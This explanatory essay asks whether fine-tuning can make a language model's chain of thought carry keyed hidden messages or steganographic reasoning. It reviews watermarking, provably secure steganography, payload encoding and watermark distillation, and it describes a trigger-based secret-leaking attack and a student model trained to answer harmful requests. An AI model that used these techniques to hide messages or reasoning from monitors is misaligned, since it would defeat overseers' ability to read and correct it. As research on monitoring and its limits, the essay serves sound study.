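# Whether fine-tuning can hide information in a language model's reasoning that only a key can decode

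## What would it mean for a model's reasoning to carry a message that only a key can decode?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Developers and safety researchers read this reasoning to learn how a model reached its answer and to catch harmful plans before the model acts on them. Reading it for these purposes makes sense only if the text means what it appears to mean and carries no other information.

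Suppose a trainer sets out to make that assumption false by training an existing model further. The model still solves problems, and its reasoning still reads normally as it sets up equations, tries cases and corrects slips. But its choices among equally good words now follow a pattern that depends on a secret number, the key. The trainer, or an accomplice who has the key, can recover a message by running a small program on the text and the key. An observer without the key finds nothing in the same text. Could anyone make such a model, and how much could a key-holder read?

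*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) considers a closely related case, in which an attacker trains a model to hide a secret in fluent prose whenever a prompt contains both the secret and a trigger. An institution that uses the model to write public statements then unknowingly publishes its own secrets, and the attacker recovers them with the key. The attack could use any kind of output, but if the secret is hidden in the model's reasoning, the model could also make use of it, because its reasoning is part of its own input.

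### Where a model's text leaves room to hide something

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If "so" and "therefore" each have a probability of one half, the software normally chooses between them at random. When a bit of a secret message determines the choice instead, the sentence reads just as well, and nobody who sees only that sentence can tell that the choice wasn't random.

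The amount of hidden information a text can hold depends on how uncertain the model is about each token. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, which leaves almost no room for a message. Mathematical working has many such places because the digits of a sum are fixed, while the prose between the formulas allows more choice. A text of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of half a bit per token could hold at most about 500 bits without disturbing the model's usual word frequencies. That is about 60 characters of plain text, and a scheme that has to survive errors would hold considerably less.

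Researchers call the written working a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares it to a journal. The model makes one pass through its network, writes down some intermediate thoughts, and reads them back in on the next pass, repeating this until it has an answer. The trace is therefore working memory as well as a record. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) explains how safety researchers hope to use this. If a model needs its trace to do a long piece of reasoning, and that reasoning is absent from the trace, then the model is presumably not doing it. This inference fails if the trace can contain the reasoning in disguise.

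To teach a model the pattern, a trainer has to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. There are two common ways to do this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies example texts and adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable. The examples often come from another model, called the teacher, and training a student model on them is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own texts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With either method, the key can stay outside the model, because whoever prepares the examples or runs the scoring uses the key and the model is trained only on the results.

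Hidden codes could also arise without a trainer intending them. The essay *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes systems that feed successful traces back into training, which rewards any correlation that helps performance, whether or not a person could interpret it. Such a code would have no key, whereas the trainer in the thought experiment chooses the code deliberately and so can choose one that requires a secret key.

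### Keys

A key is a random value that only the intended readers know. Cryptographers usually assume that the adversary knows the whole method except the key. This assumption is sensible here too, since methods leak and get published. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try one by one.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) can turn a key into a pattern. It takes the key k and some input x and returns an output F_k(x). Anyone with the key can compute the output quickly, but someone without it can't feasibly tell the outputs from coin tosses, even after seeing a great many inputs with their outputs. A trainer could let x be the last few tokens of the text and use F_k(x) to choose between "so" and "therefore". The choices would look random to an observer, but anyone with the key could recompute and check them. However, a model that learns from examples alone also lacks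 the key, so the choices would look random to it too.

"Only a key can decode it" is safer to read as "no known attack can decode it without the key", because "no feasible way" is an assumption that rests largely on the failure of past attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for parties who share a key. Neither result affected systems in use. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote in November 2026 that he had seen another, unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result.

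### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography is hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed. Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard form in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape and may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter. If they wrote in cipher, the warden would see gibberish and stop the correspondence, so each letter has to look innocent while telling the other prisoner what to do. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies this setup to language models, with a sender, a receiver and an auditor. In the thought experiment, the fine-tuned model is the prisoner who writes the letters, the key-holder is the prisoner who receives them, the observer is the warden, and the trainer is the person who taught the first prisoner the code.

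Encryption, by contrast, hides a message's content but not its existence. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic send software developers an encrypted copy of a model's raw reasoning, which the developer's program stores and returns on the next turn. The developer can see the encrypted block, which looks like random characters and grows when the model thinks for longer. The server rejects the block if anyone alters it. Ordinary software encrypts the text after the model has written it, so the model doesn't need to have learned anything. People who use the chat products see only summaries of the reasoning. A summary discards the original wording, so even someone with the key would have trouble decoding a message hidden in that wording. But a summary might preserve the pattern of reasoning moves, which *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) shows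 can also carry information.

A sender can encrypt a message before hiding it, so that an observer who discovers the hiding place still cannot read the contents. This makes it much easier for the trainer to keep the contents secret than to keep the observer from noticing anything at all, and most of the difficulty in the thought experiment lies in the second goal.

A watermark is a pattern that shows where a text came from. A company might watermark its model's output so that it can recognise that output later. It can disclose that it does this without defeating the purpose, but it keeps the key secret so that others cannot forge the mark or easily remove it.

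A backdoor stores the message in the model's weights, and someone has to type the key into the model to get it out. The goal in the blog post *llm cryptography* was to let a friend retrieve a meeting place from a small fine-tuned model this way. Given the key, the model should state the secret openly. Given any other input, including the key with one extra character, it must not reveal the secret, but it could answer "nope" every time and look suspicious. In the thought experiment, the message is already in text that everyone can see, and nobody types the key into the model. The trigger attack described earlier has features of both.

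### Three strengths of the claim

The least a key-holder might recover is a keyed mark, a statistical pattern that shows only whether the key was used. For example, the key might split the vocabulary into two halves, differently after each token, and the fine-tuned model might choose tokens from the favoured half slightly more often. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, the key-holder would expect about 100 from the favoured halves. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. It would give the key-holder good reason to think that the text came from the marked model.

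A payload is a hidden message of more than one bit. For example, the key-holder might want a four-digit door code that appeared in the model's prompt. There are 10,000 such codes, so the text has to carry a little over 13 bits, and one wrong digit makes the code useless. A payload therefore needs more text or a stronger pattern than a mark, which can be spread thinly over a long text and survive many misses. A stronger pattern is easier to notice. Fluent prose doesn't guarantee concealment either. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* reports that an earlier version of the trigger attack used patterns so simple that a defender could quickly work out where the secret was.

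In steganographic reasoning, the model itself uses the hidden content. Schulz and colleagues define this as reasoning about one subject in a text that appears to reason about another. For example, a model might write a sensible essay on the history of tea while using its phrasing to track which of five cups hides a ball through a long series of swaps, then name the right cup at the end. Schulz and colleagues used a shell game of this kind in one of their tests because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed size can follow only a limited number of swaps without writing anything down. To follow the ball, the model must repeatedly write a hidden note, read it back and update it while the essay stays on tea, whereas passing on a door code only requires writing the code once.

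Their definition does not mention a key, and a code can hide reasoning without one. With a key, the model would also have to apply it, or something equivalent, every time it wrote or read a note.

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden content by its usefulness. They compare a receiver, who can decode the text, with a "sentinel", an agent of similar ability who cannot. The steganographic gap is Δ = I_rec − I_sen, where each I is how much seeing the text improves that agent's score on a task. If a reasoning trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60, the gap is 30 percentage points, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the benefit the receiver gets. The gap depends on the choice of task and sentinel. A less capable sentinel would produce a gap even if nothing were hidden.

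Unfaithful reasoning is easy to confuse with reasoning that carries a hidden message. Reasoning is unfaithful when the displayed steps are not the ones that produced the answer. For example, a model might pick option C because a hint in the prompt pointed to it, then write a derivation of C that never mentions the hint. The derivation is misleading, but it contains no message for a key to decode.

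Encoded reasoning contains a message, but the text is visibly unusual. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned an open model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. Someone monitoring the reasoning for hidden messages would notice a page of ROT-13 and block it. *All Code, No Thought* covers 28 ciphers under the name "ciphered reasoning". Strange text isn't always encoded, though. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded trace from OpenAI's model o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding.

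Papers use these terms inconsistently. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, while *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* treats encoded reasoning as a type of steganography. A result about "encoded reasoning" may therefore concern either visible gibberish or an innocent-looking essay.

### How much the observer can see

The trainer succeeds if the key-holder can read the pattern and the observer fails to find it. The observer's chances depend on their access, which may be to a few texts, unlimited queries to the model, or its weights.

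| What the text carries | Observer has a few texts | Observer has unlimited queries | Observer has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed mark | The key reveals the mark within those texts; without it they pass for ordinary | Repeating a prompt thousands of times exposes no telltale bias | Exact probabilities and internal activity expose neither the mark nor the key |
| Payload | The key-holder recovers the whole message from the texts available | Varying the prompt, or planting a known secret in it, produces no change that looks like a code | Nobody can extract the message or the means of reading it |
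| Steganographic reasoning | The text looks like work on its apparent subject, yet the model's answer depends on the hidden steps | Comparing answers across many prompts and traces does not expose that dependence | The observer cannot use the model as its own decoder |

An observer with only a few texts will struggle to detect a hidden message. A slight preference for "therefore" in a dozen traces is weak evidence, and the observer also needs to know what an unmarked model would have written. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for reasoning traces, because collecting a sample of innocent ones requires already being able to tell which are innocent. Short texts also make decoding harder for the key-holder, so anyone who claims that fine-tuning can hide information this way has to state how much text the key-holder needs.

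With unlimited queries, an observer can detect small changes in word frequencies by repeating the same opening words many times. Suppose the mark raises the probability of "therefore" at one particular point from 50 to 52 percent. Over 100 repetitions, chance alone moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points, which hides the shift. Over 10,000 repetitions, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the shift is four standard deviations and easy to detect. The observer still has to show that the shift means something, because any fine-tuning changes a model's word frequencies, even fine-tuning that hides nothing. That requires a comparison with a model that went through the same training without the key, which an outsider will seldom have. Query access also may not let the observer edit a trace and send it back. Commercial providers' encrypted blocks, for example, prevent this.

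An observer with the weights can compute every probability exactly, inspect the network's internal activity, and retrain or alter the model at will. Unless the key arrives with each prompt, the weights also contain whatever enables the model to produce the pattern. A mark or a payload might still be unreadable to this observer, because the weights could contain enough to write the pattern while the key-holder keeps a separate secret needed to read it. Public-key encryption separates writing from reading in this way, though training may not be able to put such a scheme into a model. Steganographic reasoning is harder to protect like this because the model has to read its own hidden messages. If the key is not in the prompt, the weights must contain a working reader, and the observer can run that reader on any trace without first understanding the code.

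## Can text carry a message that nobody without the key can detect?

Hiding a message is easiest for someone who controls the software that picks the tokens, and they don't have to train anything. The model supplies its usual probabilities, and the software uses the key instead of a random number generator to choose among them. Most of the proofs about hidden text concern this arrangement, and some are very strong. They also show what a fine-tuned model would have to achieve by harder means.

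### Two definitions of secrecy

Proving that nobody can detect a message requires a definition of detection. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed one in 1998. Let P_C(x) be the probability that the sender writes text x when hiding nothing, and P_S(x) the probability of the same text when it carries a message. Cachin measured the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)), summed over all possible texts x.

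A scheme is ε-secure if this quantity is at most ε. If it is zero, the two distributions are identical, and the observer cannot tell them apart even with unlimited computing power.

The value of ε limits how well any test can detect a mark. An observer who never flags an unmarked text must miss a marked one with probability at least 2^(−ε). For the mark that raises the probability of "therefore" at one point from 50 to 52 percent, the relative entropy of that single choice is about 0.0012 bits. Relative entropies of independent observations add up, so 100 repetitions give 0.12 bits, and the observer still misses the mark at least 92 percent of the time. After 10,000 repetitions the total is nearly 12 bits and the guaranteed miss rate has dropped to about 0.03 percent, so a small ε protects only a limited amount of text.

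Cachin's observer has unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) instead defines secrecy through a game played by an observer with limited computing power, called the warden. She may first draw as many ordinary messages as she likes. She then submits messages of her choice to a second source, which either hides them in text or ignores them and returns ordinary text of the same length, and she must say which it is doing. Her advantage is the difference between how often she answers "hiding" in the two cases. The scheme is secure if every warden with a feasible running time has a negligible advantage, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows.

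Their own scheme hides one bit at a time. The sender draws a block of ordinary text and applies a keyed pseudorandom function that outputs one bit. If the output matches the bit to be sent, the sender keeps the block. Otherwise the sender draws a second block and uses it whatever its output. Without the key, the outputs look random and unrelated to the wording, so discarding blocks this way favours no wording over any other. The receiver uses the key to recompute the outputs. Nearly three eighths of the bits may be wrong, and an error-correcting code repairs the message. The scheme is as secure as the pseudorandom function, because a warden who could detect the scheme could also tell the function from a truly random one.

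The proof assumes that no block has a probability of one half or more, and that the sender can draw fresh samples from the same point in the conversation. Hopper and colleagues called this sampling the weakest point of their constructions, because a human sender may be unable to produce several independent versions of the next sentence. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom functions. In the later journal version, Hopper and colleagues showed that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample.

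A language model solves the sampling problem, since it can continue the same text a thousand times and its probabilities are available as numbers. It also provides a clear standard of comparison, which is the text the same model produces, with the same weights, when its tokens are chosen with true random numbers. The objection by Anwar and colleagues that nobody has a reference sample of reasoning traces without hidden messages therefore does not apply here.

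### Choosing tokens with a key

Gumbel-max sampling uses those numbers directly and throws no text away. Scott Aaronson and Jan Hendrik Kirchner introduced it as a watermark for language models. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives its proofs and builds an improved watermark on it.

To choose each token, the software first takes the last few tokens, w. For every token v in the vocabulary, it feeds v, w and the key into a pseudorandom function and gets a number R_v between 0 and 1. The model computes the probability p_v of each token as usual. The software then writes the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v). When p_v is small, the exponent 1/p_v is large, and raising a number below 1 to a large power makes it much smaller, so an improbable token can be chosen only if its R_v is close to 1.

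Here is one such choice among three tokens, under two different keys:

| Token | Probability p | R under key A | R^(1/p) | R under key B | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| therefore | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| hence | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Key A produces "therefore". Key B produces "so", although "hence" has the higher R, because "so" is the more probable token.

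Across all keys, the rule still chooses each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. If R_v is uniformly random, −ln R_v behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens on average once per unit of time. Dividing by p_v changes the average wait to 1/p_v, and the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) is the one with the shortest wait. The choice is like taking the first bus to arrive when three lines run at random, with on average five, three and two buses an hour. That bus belongs to the first line 50 percent of the time, the second 30 percent and the third 20 percent. In general, token v has the shortest wait with probability p_v divided by the sum of all the probabilities, which equals p_v because the sum is 1.

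To check a text, the key-holder recomputes the number R_t that belongs to the token actually written at each position t, and adds up a score over all T tokens:

S = −Σ ln(1 − R_t).

Computing the score takes only the text and the key, not the model or the prompt. In unmarked text, the numbers R_t are uniformly random, and each term of the sum has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. In marked text they tend to be higher, because the method favors tokens with high numbers. The choice in the table contributes about 1.78 to the score, averaged over keys. A single token reveals little, though. For example, "so" under key B contributes only 0.92, less than the average for unmarked text.

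### How entropy limits the mark

Over T tokens of unmarked text, the score has mean T and standard deviation √T. Its exact distribution is known (a gamma distribution), so the key-holder can fix the rate of false alarms in advance. For marked text, Sander and colleagues give the bound

E(S) ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1)H ≈ T + 0.645H,

where H is the total entropy of the choices, measured with natural logarithms. The unit is then the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

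For 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, H is 500, and the expected score is at least 1,322. Unmarked text would score 1,000, give or take 32. The difference is ten standard deviations, so the key-holder can be practically certain that the text is marked. For 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each, the expected score is about 106, while unmarked text would score 100, give or take 10. That difference is too small for the key-holder to detect the mark reliably.

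Longer text makes the message easier for the key-holder to detect, but only slowly, because the signal grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to √T. To reach four standard deviations, the key-holder needs about 150 tokens at an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, 3,850 tokens at 0.1 nats and 385,000 tokens at 0.01 nats. Each tenfold drop in entropy requires a hundred times as much text.

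The mark is harder to detect in reasoning traces because many of their tokens are near-certain. If only one candidate is plausible, the model picks it whatever its R, so the position adds noise to the score but no signal. Take a trace of 1,000 tokens in which 900 are certain and 100 have an entropy of 1 nat each. The mark raises the expected score by about 65, which is only two standard deviations. If the key-holder could score the 100 uncertain tokens alone, the standard deviation would fall to 10, and the same increase would be about 6.5 standard deviations.

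TextSeal does something close to this. A second model, which may be smaller than the one that wrote the text, estimates the entropy at every position, and the detector uses that estimate to give each token a weight between 0.1 and 1. In the example, this weighting would recover nearly all of the lost signal and leave the mark about six standard deviations above the noise. So a long trace of mostly formulas can still carry a readable mark if it contains enough ordinary prose and the key-holder can tell which positions were uncertain.

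No scheme can undetectably mark text that contains too little randomness, however well it scores the text. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They measure randomness by a text's empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the model writes exactly that text, which is the number of random bits that went into it. If a scheme regularly marks texts with an empirical entropy of at most t bits, an observer can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t, because at most 2^t different texts can be that probable and the observer can count how often each one appears. Counting is easy for t = 10, where there are at most about a thousand such texts, but infeasible for t = 100.

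High average entropy does not guarantee that a model's answers can be marked undetectably. Christ and colleagues describe a model that nearly always returns an empty answer and very occasionally returns a long string of random bits. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet no undetectable scheme can mark more than a tiny fraction of its answers.

### One token, one text, many texts

The proof that Gumbel-max sampling leaves the probabilities unchanged averages over all possible keys, but an observer studying a deployed system sees text generated with one key, used repeatedly. How well a scheme preserves the probabilities depends on how much of that repeated use its guarantee covers.

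The weakest guarantee is that each token, averaged over keys, follows the model's probabilities. Gumbel-max sampling has this property, but it doesn't guarantee that a whole text has the right distribution. If the same window of tokens occurs twice in one text, the function returns the same numbers both times. If the model's probabilities are also the same, the next token will be too, whereas independent draws would sometimes differ. In bad cases the text falls into a loop.

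Preserving the distribution of one whole text therefore takes an extra precaution. The software can keep a list of the windows it has already used and switch to true random numbers whenever one recurs. Sander and colleagues left this out of their main tests, on the grounds that windows of three or more tokens seldom repeat. In mathematical reasoning, with its stock phrases and recurring expressions, they may repeat more often. (Repeated windows matter for training too, since a model can learn only from patterns that recur.)

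Even a scheme that leaves the distribution of each single text unchanged can be detected across many texts generated with one key. Plain Gumbel-max sampling returns the same answer each time a user repeats a prompt, so an observer who asks the same question three times will notice. TextSeal reduces this problem by switching at random between two keys, but when it uses both equally, it needs twice as much text to detect the mark with the same confidence. Answers then vary somewhat, but someone who repeats a prompt can still detect the mark, because at most two tokens can follow any given text, where the original model might have allowed dozens.

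The guarantees of other schemes extend beyond one text, but only within limits. The method in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, 2023) preserves the distribution up to a maximum amount of generated text. It uses a long sequence of random numbers computed from the key, and the detector checks whether the text aligns with that sequence. Christ and colleagues describe a similar limit in Aaronson's project, where the guarantee appeared to hold only as long as no two outputs shared a passage of a certain length. An observer who can choose the prompts can easily produce two outputs that share such a passage.

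### A watermark that survives repeated queries

Christ and colleagues removed this last restriction. Their observer can send as many prompts as a feasible running time allows, choose each one based on earlier answers, and has access to the original model for comparison. Without the key, the observer still does only negligibly better than guessing at telling the two systems apart.

The method treats each token as a short string of bits (17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens) and chooses one bit at a time. For each bit, the software computes a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p, the model's probability that the bit is 1. Since u looks uniform, the bit is 1 with probability p. The key-holder later recomputes each u and scores how well it agrees with the bit, much as in Gumbel-max sampling.

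The software must avoid using the same u twice. If it computed u from the key and the position alone, every repetition of a prompt would give the same answer. It also needs a label that is new for each response and that the key-holder can recover from the text. The software therefore uses true random numbers to generate the start of each response, and keeps a running total of the empirical entropy. Once the total reaches λ bits, where λ is the key length, it takes everything written so far as the label r and computes each later u from the key, r and the position. If λ is 128, the same label will practically never occur twice. The text doesn't mark where r ends, so the detector tries every possible place and looks for an unusually high score in the text that follows.

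The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, the key stays secret, and the software has access to the model's probabilities at every step. Unlike the scheme of Hopper and colleagues, this scheme needs no minimum entropy to remain undetectable. If an observer sends a prompt with only one possible answer, the running total never rises and the software never starts marking, so there is nothing to detect. The drawback is that such answers carry no mark.

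In practice the label can be long. With a 128-bit key and an average entropy of half a bit per token, it takes up the first 256 tokens, so a shorter trace ends before the mark begins. The detection threshold in the proof is also so strict that, with a 128-bit key and 1 bit of entropy per token, a text would need roughly 580,000 tokens to pass it. A practical detector could use a much lower threshold and accept a small, known rate of false alarms. The theorem shows that the secrecy is possible, but it gives little indication of how well a given scheme would work on a trace of ordinary length.

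The restriction to observers with feasible computing power is also necessary. With unlimited time, an observer could collect a moderate number of texts and try every possible key until one gave suspiciously high scores. A scheme can prevent this only if its key is long enough that no part is ever used twice, which limits how much text it can mark.

Christ and colleagues proved that a user can remove any undetectable watermark if the system lets users supply the beginning of an answer. The user requests one token, adds it to the prompt, requests the next, and so on. An observer can measure the distribution of a single next token very accurately by repeating the request, so an undetectable scheme has to leave that distribution almost unchanged. Text assembled from these tokens is therefore ordinary text from the original model. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, generating an 8,000-token answer this way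 would have cost $960 instead of 48 cents.

### From a mark to a message

The obvious way to make a watermark carry a message is to prepare a separate key for each possible message and mark the text with the matching key. A four-digit door code would take 10,000 keys, all of which the receiver would have to test, and each bit added to the message would double that number.

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) sends the message one symbol at a time. The pseudorandom function takes the current symbol as an additional input, so a 0 and a 1 lead to different values of u. The receiver keeps a running score for each possible symbol, accepts the first symbol whose score passes a threshold, and then resets all the scores to zero. Sender and receiver don't need to agree on where one symbol ends and the next begins. The scores rise slowly in predictable text, so each symbol takes longer to send.

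With a low threshold, symbols go through quickly but some arrive wrong. The sender can also run the receiver's calculation, so it sees each error as it happens. It can then correct the error with the alphabet's third symbol, a backspace, which deletes the last symbol received. If a fraction ε of the symbols arrive wrong, a message of k bits takes about k/(1 − 2ε) symbols, so the method works as long as fewer than half the symbols arrive wrong.

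Zamir demonstrated this by having Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write a polite email asking a professor for an easier exam. The email carries the initials "OZ" in 10 bits, which took 18 symbols to transmit, including four backspaces. In tests with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 20-token responses held about 4 bits on average, and 100-token responses held about 18. At that rate, the door code would fit into about 70 or 80 tokens.

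A modern reasoning model would probably need more text. Zamir noted that Llama 2 already had relatively low entropy and adjusted the scoring for it. The tests also used a simplified version that is undetectable only for a single response. Like the watermark it extends, the full version begins with a label containing λ bits of true randomness. It then uses more text for an ordinary watermark that shows the receiver where the label ended, and the message starts after that. However, Zamir did not seriously try to raise the rate and expected others to improve it considerably.

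Secrecy in the full version rests on the same assumptions as the watermark, but successful decoding also requires entropy to be spread fairly evenly through the text. The theorem requires that every stretch of r tokens, beyond some minimum length r₀, contain at least 10√r ln r bits of entropy. Ordinary language meets this condition easily in long texts, because its entropy grows in proportion to r. The guaranteed payload is then proportional to the length of the text divided by r₀. A reasoning trace with long blocks of routine algebra has a large r₀, so its guaranteed payload is small. Zamir left robustness to editing mostly to future work, and a full rephrasing should destroy the message.

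Cachin's stricter standard, a relative entropy of exactly zero, can also be met. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) start from a message that the sender has encrypted so that every bit string is equally likely. They then use a coupling, which is a joint distribution of encrypted message and text that preserves the distribution of each. With the three tokens from the table, for example, the sender writes "so" if the encrypted bit is 0, and if it is 1, writes "therefore" with probability 0.6 and "hence" with probability 0.4. Since the bit is 0 half the time, the tokens appear with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, exactly as they would without a message, and the receiver can read the bit without error.

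Probabilities don't always divide so evenly. With two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, the sender can always write the first token for a 0, but must also write it a fifth of the time for a 1. A receiver who sees the first token can then be only five-sixths sure of a 0, and needs later tokens to become more certain. Many couplings are possible, including one in which the text is independent of the message. The information that the text carries about the message is H(message) + H(text) − H(message and text together). The first two terms are fixed, so the coupling with the smallest joint entropy carries the most information. Finding it exactly is hard in general, but using an approximation reduces only capacity, not secrecy, because every coupling preserves the probabilities of the text.

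Perfect hiding requires two things. First, the encrypted message must be truly random, which takes a secret key as long as all the messages together. With an ordinary short key, the bits only look random, and the guarantee holds only against observers with feasible computing power. Second, the receiver must know the probabilities from which the sender chose, which for a language model means having the same model and prompt. Christ and colleagues rejected this second requirement for watermarks because someone who checks an essay seldom has the prompt that produced it. In the thought experiment, an accomplice who had only the reasoning trace could use Zamir's scheme but not this one.

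### The sampler and the weights

With the right software, text can carry a mark or a short message that nobody without the key can feasibly detect. The main drawback is that the text must be long enough. All of these methods change the sampler, the software that turns probabilities into tokens, but not the model's weights, so the key has to be present whenever the model writes. An observer who inspected the weights would find an ordinary model, and anyone who ran it with a standard sampler would get ordinary text.

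In the thought experiment, by contrast, somebody other than the trainer runs the model, with a sampler that uses true random numbers, so the pattern has to come from the probabilities themselves. If a model fully learned the choice that key A makes in the table, it would give "therefore" a probability close to 1 at that point, where the original model gave it 0.3. A model that imitated the key less closely would change the probability by less, but would still have to change it.

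The undetectability theorem cannot apply to such a model. A standard sampler draws each token afresh from the model's probabilities given the text so far, and generating text this way removes an undetectable watermark. The text can therefore carry a mark only if the model's probabilities differ somewhere from the original model's. If they differ enough for a key-holder to read something, an observer who has the original model and can supply the beginning of an answer can in principle detect the difference by sampling repeatedly.

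## Can supervised fine-tuning put a keyed pattern into a model's reasoning?

One way to put a keyed pattern into a model's weights is to run a teacher model with a keyed sampler and fine-tune a student on the text it generates. A student that imitates the teacher's word choices closely enough should repeat some of them even with an ordinary sampler. Researchers have tried this since 2023, first with web text and chatbot answers, then in 2026 with reasoning traces.

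### Students of watermarked teachers

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) called this watermark distillation. They wanted to watermark open models, which users can run with any sampler. In one version of the method, the student learns to match the teacher's keyed probabilities for every possible next token. In the other, it trains only on text the teacher generated.

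For the text-only version, Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. They trained the student on 640,000 watermarked texts of 256 tokens each, about 164 million tokens. The student then wrote 200-token continuations of news articles with a standard sampler, and they ran the watermark's detector on these continuations. The detector returns a p-value, the probability that a text with no connection to the key would score at least as high. Unmarked text has a median p-value of 0.5.

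| Watermark | Window | Median p-value, teacher | Median p-value, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured part of the vocabulary | none | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Favoured part of the vocabulary | 1 token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Favoured part of the vocabulary | 2 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max sampling | 2 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max sampling | 3 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
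| Gumbel-max sampling | 4 tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

The window is the number of preceding tokens that the software feeds into the pseudorandom function along with the key. With no window, the key favours the same quarter of the vocabulary everywhere, and the student learned that preference almost perfectly. As the window grew, the teacher's mark stayed about equally strong, but the student's weakened quickly because each longer sequence of tokens occurs less often in the training text. More training helped somewhat. When Gu and colleagues trained a student five times as long on the favoured-vocabulary mark with a two-token window, this time with access to the teacher's probabilities, its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

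So a model's weights can hold a keyed pattern that appears in its text under ordinary sampling. But the strongest marks were not well hidden. In the texts of the student that learned Gumbel-max sampling with a two-token window, 34 percent of three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3 percent for the original model. A reader would notice this repetition without any key. The student learned it from its teacher, whose keyed sampler tended to get stuck in loops. Further fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed the mark.

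Gu and colleagues also showed that a student model can forge a watermark. They trained a less cautious model on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test. The student complied with 71 percent of those requests, and its harmful answers carried Llama 2-Chat's watermark with a median p-value of 0.002. Anyone with enough watermarked text can therefore train a model to write more of it, so a key-holder who finds the watermark can't be sure which model wrote the text.

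### Radioactivity

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) studied whether a small amount of watermarked text in a student's training data still leaves a trace in the student. In their scenario, Alice sells access to a watermarked model, and Bob fine-tunes his own model on a dataset that includes some of her model's answers. Her watermark is radioactive if she can detect from Bob's model that he trained it on those answers.

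The ordinary watermark detector works poorly on Bob's texts. The key favours different tokens after each window, so Bob's model can only have learned which tokens to prefer after windows that appeared in the marked part of its training data. Most windows in a new text did not appear there, so they add only noise.

Sander and colleagues therefore looked for the signal where it was most likely to be. If Alice can run Bob's model, she feeds it watermarked text from her own model and checks, at each position, whether its most likely next token is one that her key favours. She can score millions of tokens this way. She counts each combination of window and token only once, because a repeat adds no new evidence. She also has to skip windows that occurred earlier in the same input, since Bob's model might be copying the watermarked text.

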